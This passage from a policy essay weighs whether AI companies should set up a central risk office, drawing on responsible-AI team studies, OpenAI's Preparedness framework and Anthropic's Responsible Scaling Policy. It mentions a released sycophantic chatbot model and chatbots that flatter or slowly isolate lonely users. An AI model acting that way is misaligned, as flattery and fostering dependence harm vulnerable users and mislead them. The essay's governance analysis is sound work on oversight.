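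These results are also hard to apply to AI. A bank loses its own money on a bad loan, which gives its directors a reason to listen to the risk officer. A chatbot company, however, may earn more from a lonely user than from one with a busy social life. Its risk office would often have to argue for changes that reduce the company's income, with no loan losses to cite in support.

Studies of responsible-AI teams, which companies set up to deal with bias and similar harms, suggest what problems a single AI risk office could face. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that companies mostly acted on such harms in response to outside pressure, for example from the press. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches and numerical targets.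 They also lost contacts they relied on in frequent reorganizations, and people who raised problems took a personal risk.

These interview studies predate the current generation of AI, but OpenAI's recent history fits the point about reorganizations. TNW counts the Preparedness team as the third safety structure OpenAI has dismantled, after its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. A legal duty placed on the board is harder to remove than a central office, which a company can eliminate in a single reorganization.

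### Would the office become another silo?

The main objection to a central office is that it would come to favour some risks over others. OpenAI's experience supports this. According to Stelling and colleagues, to qualify for tracking under the company's framework of 15 April 2025, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The risk that a chatbot slowly isolates its users is plausible and perhaps severe, but it isn't instantaneous and is very hard to measure. OpenAI had a central risk team when it began releasing its sycophantic model on 24 April, but sycophancy was not part of that team's job.

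The Preparedness team was never meant to cover every AI risk, as supporters of a central office could point out, but an office with a wider remit would still have to choose what to work on, and the law would push it to focus on disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet American and European rules, uses much the same threshold of mass deaths or enormous losses as California's reporting law. It covers hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and its examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference. An office that has to file reports on these subjects will probably hire people who understand them.

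A better reply is that independent reviewers can correct the office's choices, but this depends on what they have to check. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Such a reviewer could confirm that staff had run every weapons test without asking why nobody had tested for flattery. Anthropic also lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can go to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a good way around an obstructive boss, but the policy is about catastrophic risks, so an employee worried about lonely users would have no breach to report.

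Schuett's internal auditors could do more, because he would let them run open-ended audits to look for risks that everyone else had missed. They could also hire a red team to do this. He admits that auditors with AI expertise were still rare in 2022.

User reports are the other possible correction, because a worried relative can report a problem without knowing the company's categories. OpenAI accepts reports of possible incidents through support tickets, online forms, employees and the press. Staff then decide whether a report counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant teams. OpenAI describes its incident plan as broad, but the framework does not list the kinds of incident that qualify. Defining them narrowly would recreate the silo, because staff would discard the reports that fell outside the definition.

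As a safeguard, someone outside the office could read a random sample of the rejected reports at little cost. If 1% of them described a harm that was missing from the office's list, a sample of 300 would include three on average and would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The reader should probably be a psychologist or a social worker who is told to note anything worrying and is given no list of categories. The method works badly for rare harms. If only one rejected report in 10,000 described the harm, the same sample would have a 3% chance of finding it, so the company would also need to search all its reports for keywords.

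Even an office that notices the right harm needs some power over releases. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing their power to override the group. That would help if the group was right, but a group with a final veto could also block a useful model because it gives too much weight to the risk it focuses on, or approve a harmful one with no one to correct it. A company could instead let its leaders overrule the office if they sent the board a written reason that named the harm. The board would then have a dated record of who had known about the harm if it later occurred. Anthropic already does part of this by sending its board the internal reviewers' comments along with each decision.
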